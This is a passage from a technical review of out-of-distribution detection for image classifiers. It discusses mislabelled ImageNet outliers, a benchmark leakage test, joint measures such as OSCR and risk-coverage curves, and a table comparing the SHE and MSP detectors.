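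Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give a rough measure of the effect on real data. They ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L and picked the best one for each test set. On 11 older test sets, the lowest FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% and averaged about 23%. They then pooled the 2,715 images from these sets that the NINCO team had checked and kept, and the lowest FPR95 on the pool was 12.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the pool contains the 11 sets in different proportions.

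Rozumnyi and colleagues focused mainly on the opposite error, outliers hidden among the ID images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of the 2,597, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined when they disagreed. The annotators found that 962 images did show an ImageNet class and that 980 were too ambiguous to label. The other 655 clearly showed something else. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

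These 655 images became a new and very hard OOD test set. On EVA02-L, the best detector accepts 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD. The margin of error from using only 655 images is at most 3.9 points, far less than the gap. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, since a user would have to choose a detector before seeing the test results.

The images are probably hard partly because they went through the same collection process as the ID data, so a detector can't exploit differences in style between two collections. But they were also included because somebody once mistook them for an ImageNet class. The 65% is therefore an estimate for outliers of this kind, and ordinary near-OOD images should be easier.

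The effect on existing benchmarks is modest. A detector that accepts 65% of the 655 hidden outliers flags about 230 of them. At the usual threshold it also flags around 2,400 ordinary validation images, so roughly 9% of its apparent false alarms would be real outliers.

Balachandran's leakage test, from July 2026, checks for a third problem, supposedly unfamiliar test classes that were in the training data. In a collection of scanned documents, memos were meant to be the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of ID data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5%, and the detector under study had 32.6%, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, these rose to 93.7% and 91.1%.

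The test flags a benchmark if a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separates in-distribution from OOD data with an AUROC of at least 95%, while the best ordinary detector stays below 65%. A class that the network has learned is easy to separate with labels, but a detector fitted on that class tends to treat it as in-distribution. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings.

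Balachandran then ran it on 24 standard pairs of image datasets, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It flagged only one pair, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair, because the outliers were absent from the fitting data. So the standard pairs appear to be free of this kind of leak.

The test cannot detect ID objects among the outliers, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about contaminated ImageNet test sets. One pair that passed the test uses STL-10 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 network, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. By the definitions used here, most of those "outliers" are ID images with covariate shift.

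### Measures that join classification and detection

AUROC counts accepting an ID image as a success even if the classifier mislabels it, whereas a joint measure also requires the correct label.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots two quantities as the threshold λ changes:

- correct classification rate = the share of ID inputs with a correct label and S(x) ≥ λ
- false positive rate = the share of OOD inputs with S(x) ≥ λ

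Apart from ties, the area under this curve is the probability that a random ID input has the correct label and also scores higher than a random outlier. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

area = a · AUROC(correct)

where AUROC(correct) uses only the correctly classified ID inputs. Ordinary AUROC adds a second term, (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect), which rewards the system for accepting misclassified inputs.

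For example, take a classifier that labels four of five ID images correctly, and give two detectors the same five outliers:

| | Correctly classified ID images | Misclassified ID image | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from detector A | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5 | 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Scores from detector B | 10, 9, 7, 6 | 1 | 8, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

There are 25 pairs of one ID image and one outlier. Detector A ranks every ID image above four outliers, so its AUROC is 20/25, or 80%. Only 16 of those 20 pairs contain a correctly classified image, so the area under its OSCR curve is 16/25, or 64%. Detector B ranks the correctly classified images above the outlier in 18 pairs and the misclassified one above no outliers, so both measures are 18/25, or 72%. Detector A therefore has the higher AUROC but the smaller area under the OSCR curve.

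Real detectors can also rank differently on AUROC and OSCR. If a network with 80% accuracy matched the averages found by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM would have the higher AUROC (89.7%, against 86.1% for MSP), but MSP would have the larger area under the OSCR curve (72.6%, against 71.7% for GRAM).

Readers usually can't calculate this area from published results, because papers leave out AUROC(incorrect), which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On the far sets of CIFAR-100, G-ODIN has an AUROC of 85.67% and an accuracy of 74.46%, so its area is between 60.1% and 74.5%. For MSP on an ordinary network, the range is 55.0% to 77.3%. G-ODIN's range lies entirely within MSP's, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether G-ODIN's better detection outweighs its lower accuracy on this measure.

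Risk-coverage curves are another option. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong, counting every accepted outlier as an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are outliers and the system accepts 800 correctly labelled images, 60 mislabelled ones and 40 outliers. Coverage is 90% and risk is 100/900, or 11.1%. If only ten of the 1,000 inputs were outliers, the same system would have a coverage of 95% and a risk of 7.4%. The curve is therefore useful to someone who knows how common outliers will be, but figures from test sets with different proportions of outliers are not comparable.

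Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same idea to covariate shift. In their model-specific view, a system should accept an input only if its classifier labels it correctly, so the correct decision depends on the network. This resembles the failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly, and a CLIP version labels 60.6% correctly. At the usual threshold, MSP accepts 71.6% of these images with the ordinary network and 92.3% with CLIP. A benchmark that requires all drawings to be flagged would penalise CLIP for accepting more of them, although many of the accepted answers are right. A benchmark that requires them all to be accepted would give CLIP credit even for the images it accepts but mislabels, which make up at least 32% of the total.

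Averly and Chao also set the threshold differently, so that it accepts 95% of correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images. Suppose 800 of 1,000 ID images are correctly classified. The usual threshold rejects 50 images, of which perhaps 35 are misclassified and 15 are correctly classified. Their threshold can reject 40 correctly classified images (5% of 800), so it can be set higher and catch more outliers. On a ResNet-50, this improved all five detectors they tested. MSP improved the most and ended up about level with the newer detectors.

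MSP was also the best of the five at rejecting misclassified ID images on every network, and generally at separating correct from incorrect answers on altered images. No detector was best on every task. Averly and Chao left out ReAct because it can change the classifier's labels, which would have changed the set of inputs it should accept.

### Objections to joint measures

A joint measure makes it harder to tell whether the classifier or the detector has improved. If MSP's average figures from Krumpl and colleagues are held fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% adds 9.1 points to the OSCR area but only 2.3 to AUROC. Ranking systems by OSCR area could therefore amount to ranking their classifiers.

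The F1 score that Averly and Chao use for altered images has a similar weakness. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted images that are correctly labelled, with recall, the share of correctly labelled images that the system accepts. A system that accepted every image in ImageNet-R would detect nothing, but its F1 score would be 53% with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 75% with CLIP. Averly and Chao found that networks with higher accuracy on altered images also had higher F1 scores, but some of that relationship follows automatically from how F1 is calculated.

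The set of inputs that a system should accept also depends on its classifier. A weak classifier may label only the clearest photographs correctly, and those are the easiest to tell apart from outliers. It can then look better at detection than a stronger classifier, which also has to accept the difficult images it labels correctly.

The OSCR area and the risk-coverage curve treat all mistakes of a given type as equally serious, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a dog with a truck. Joint measures are also unsuitable for a biologist who wants to find new species, because they count a misclassified known species as something to flag. Averly and Chao avoid some of these problems by reporting results separately for ID images, altered images and new classes. That seems better than a single joint score, as long as papers also report ID accuracy.

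### A table that shows the exchange

The table below compares SHE, the detector based on stored class averages, with MSP on ImageNet-1K, using figures from Zhang and colleagues and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The network is a ResNet-50 unless the table names another.

| Measure (%) | MSP | SHE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, SSB-hard (near) | 72.09 | 71.08 | −1.01 |
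| AUROC, NINCO (near) | 79.95 | 76.49 | −3.46 |
| AUROC, iNaturalist (far) | 88.41 | 92.65 | +4.24 |
| AUROC, Textures (far) | 82.43 | 93.60 | +11.17 |
| AUROC, OpenImage-O (far) | 84.86 | 86.52 | +1.66 |
| Average AUROC, near sets | 76.02 | 73.78 | −2.24 |
| Average AUROC, far sets | 85.23 | 90.92 | +5.69 |
| Average AUROC, all five sets | 81.55 | 84.07 | +2.52 |
| ID accuracy | 76.18 | 76.18 | 0 |
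| Full-spectrum AUROC, near sets | 60.79 | 61.21 | +0.42 |
| Full-spectrum AUROC, far sets | 72.32 | 83.04 | +10.72 |
| Accuracy, with altered images included | 54.35 | 54.35 | 0 |
| Average AUROC on RegNet | 88.05 | 87.23 | −0.82 |
| Average AUROC on DenseNet | 79.80 | 81.21 | +1.41 |
| Average AUROC on Wide ResNet | 83.19 | 77.67 | −5.52 |
| Average AUROC on ResNeXt | 82.00 | 79.97 | −2.03 |
| Area under the OSCR curve | not published | not published | – |

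The ResNet-50 results come from a single trained network. For a method with tuned constants, the table would need another row listing the outliers used to choose them.

A paper that reported only the five-set average could present SHE as a 2.5-point improvement over MSP. Textures accounts for 2.2 of those points, and SHE is worse on both near sets. If a user's outliers were a mixture of the near and far sets, MSP would have the higher AUROC whenever more than about 72% were near. The gain also does not appear on three of the four other networks.

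Reporting only AUROC can also hide an increase in false alarms. On OpenImage-O, SHE's AUROC is 1.7 points higher than MSP's, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, SHE wrongly flags 55.0% of ID images, compared with 50.1% for MSP.
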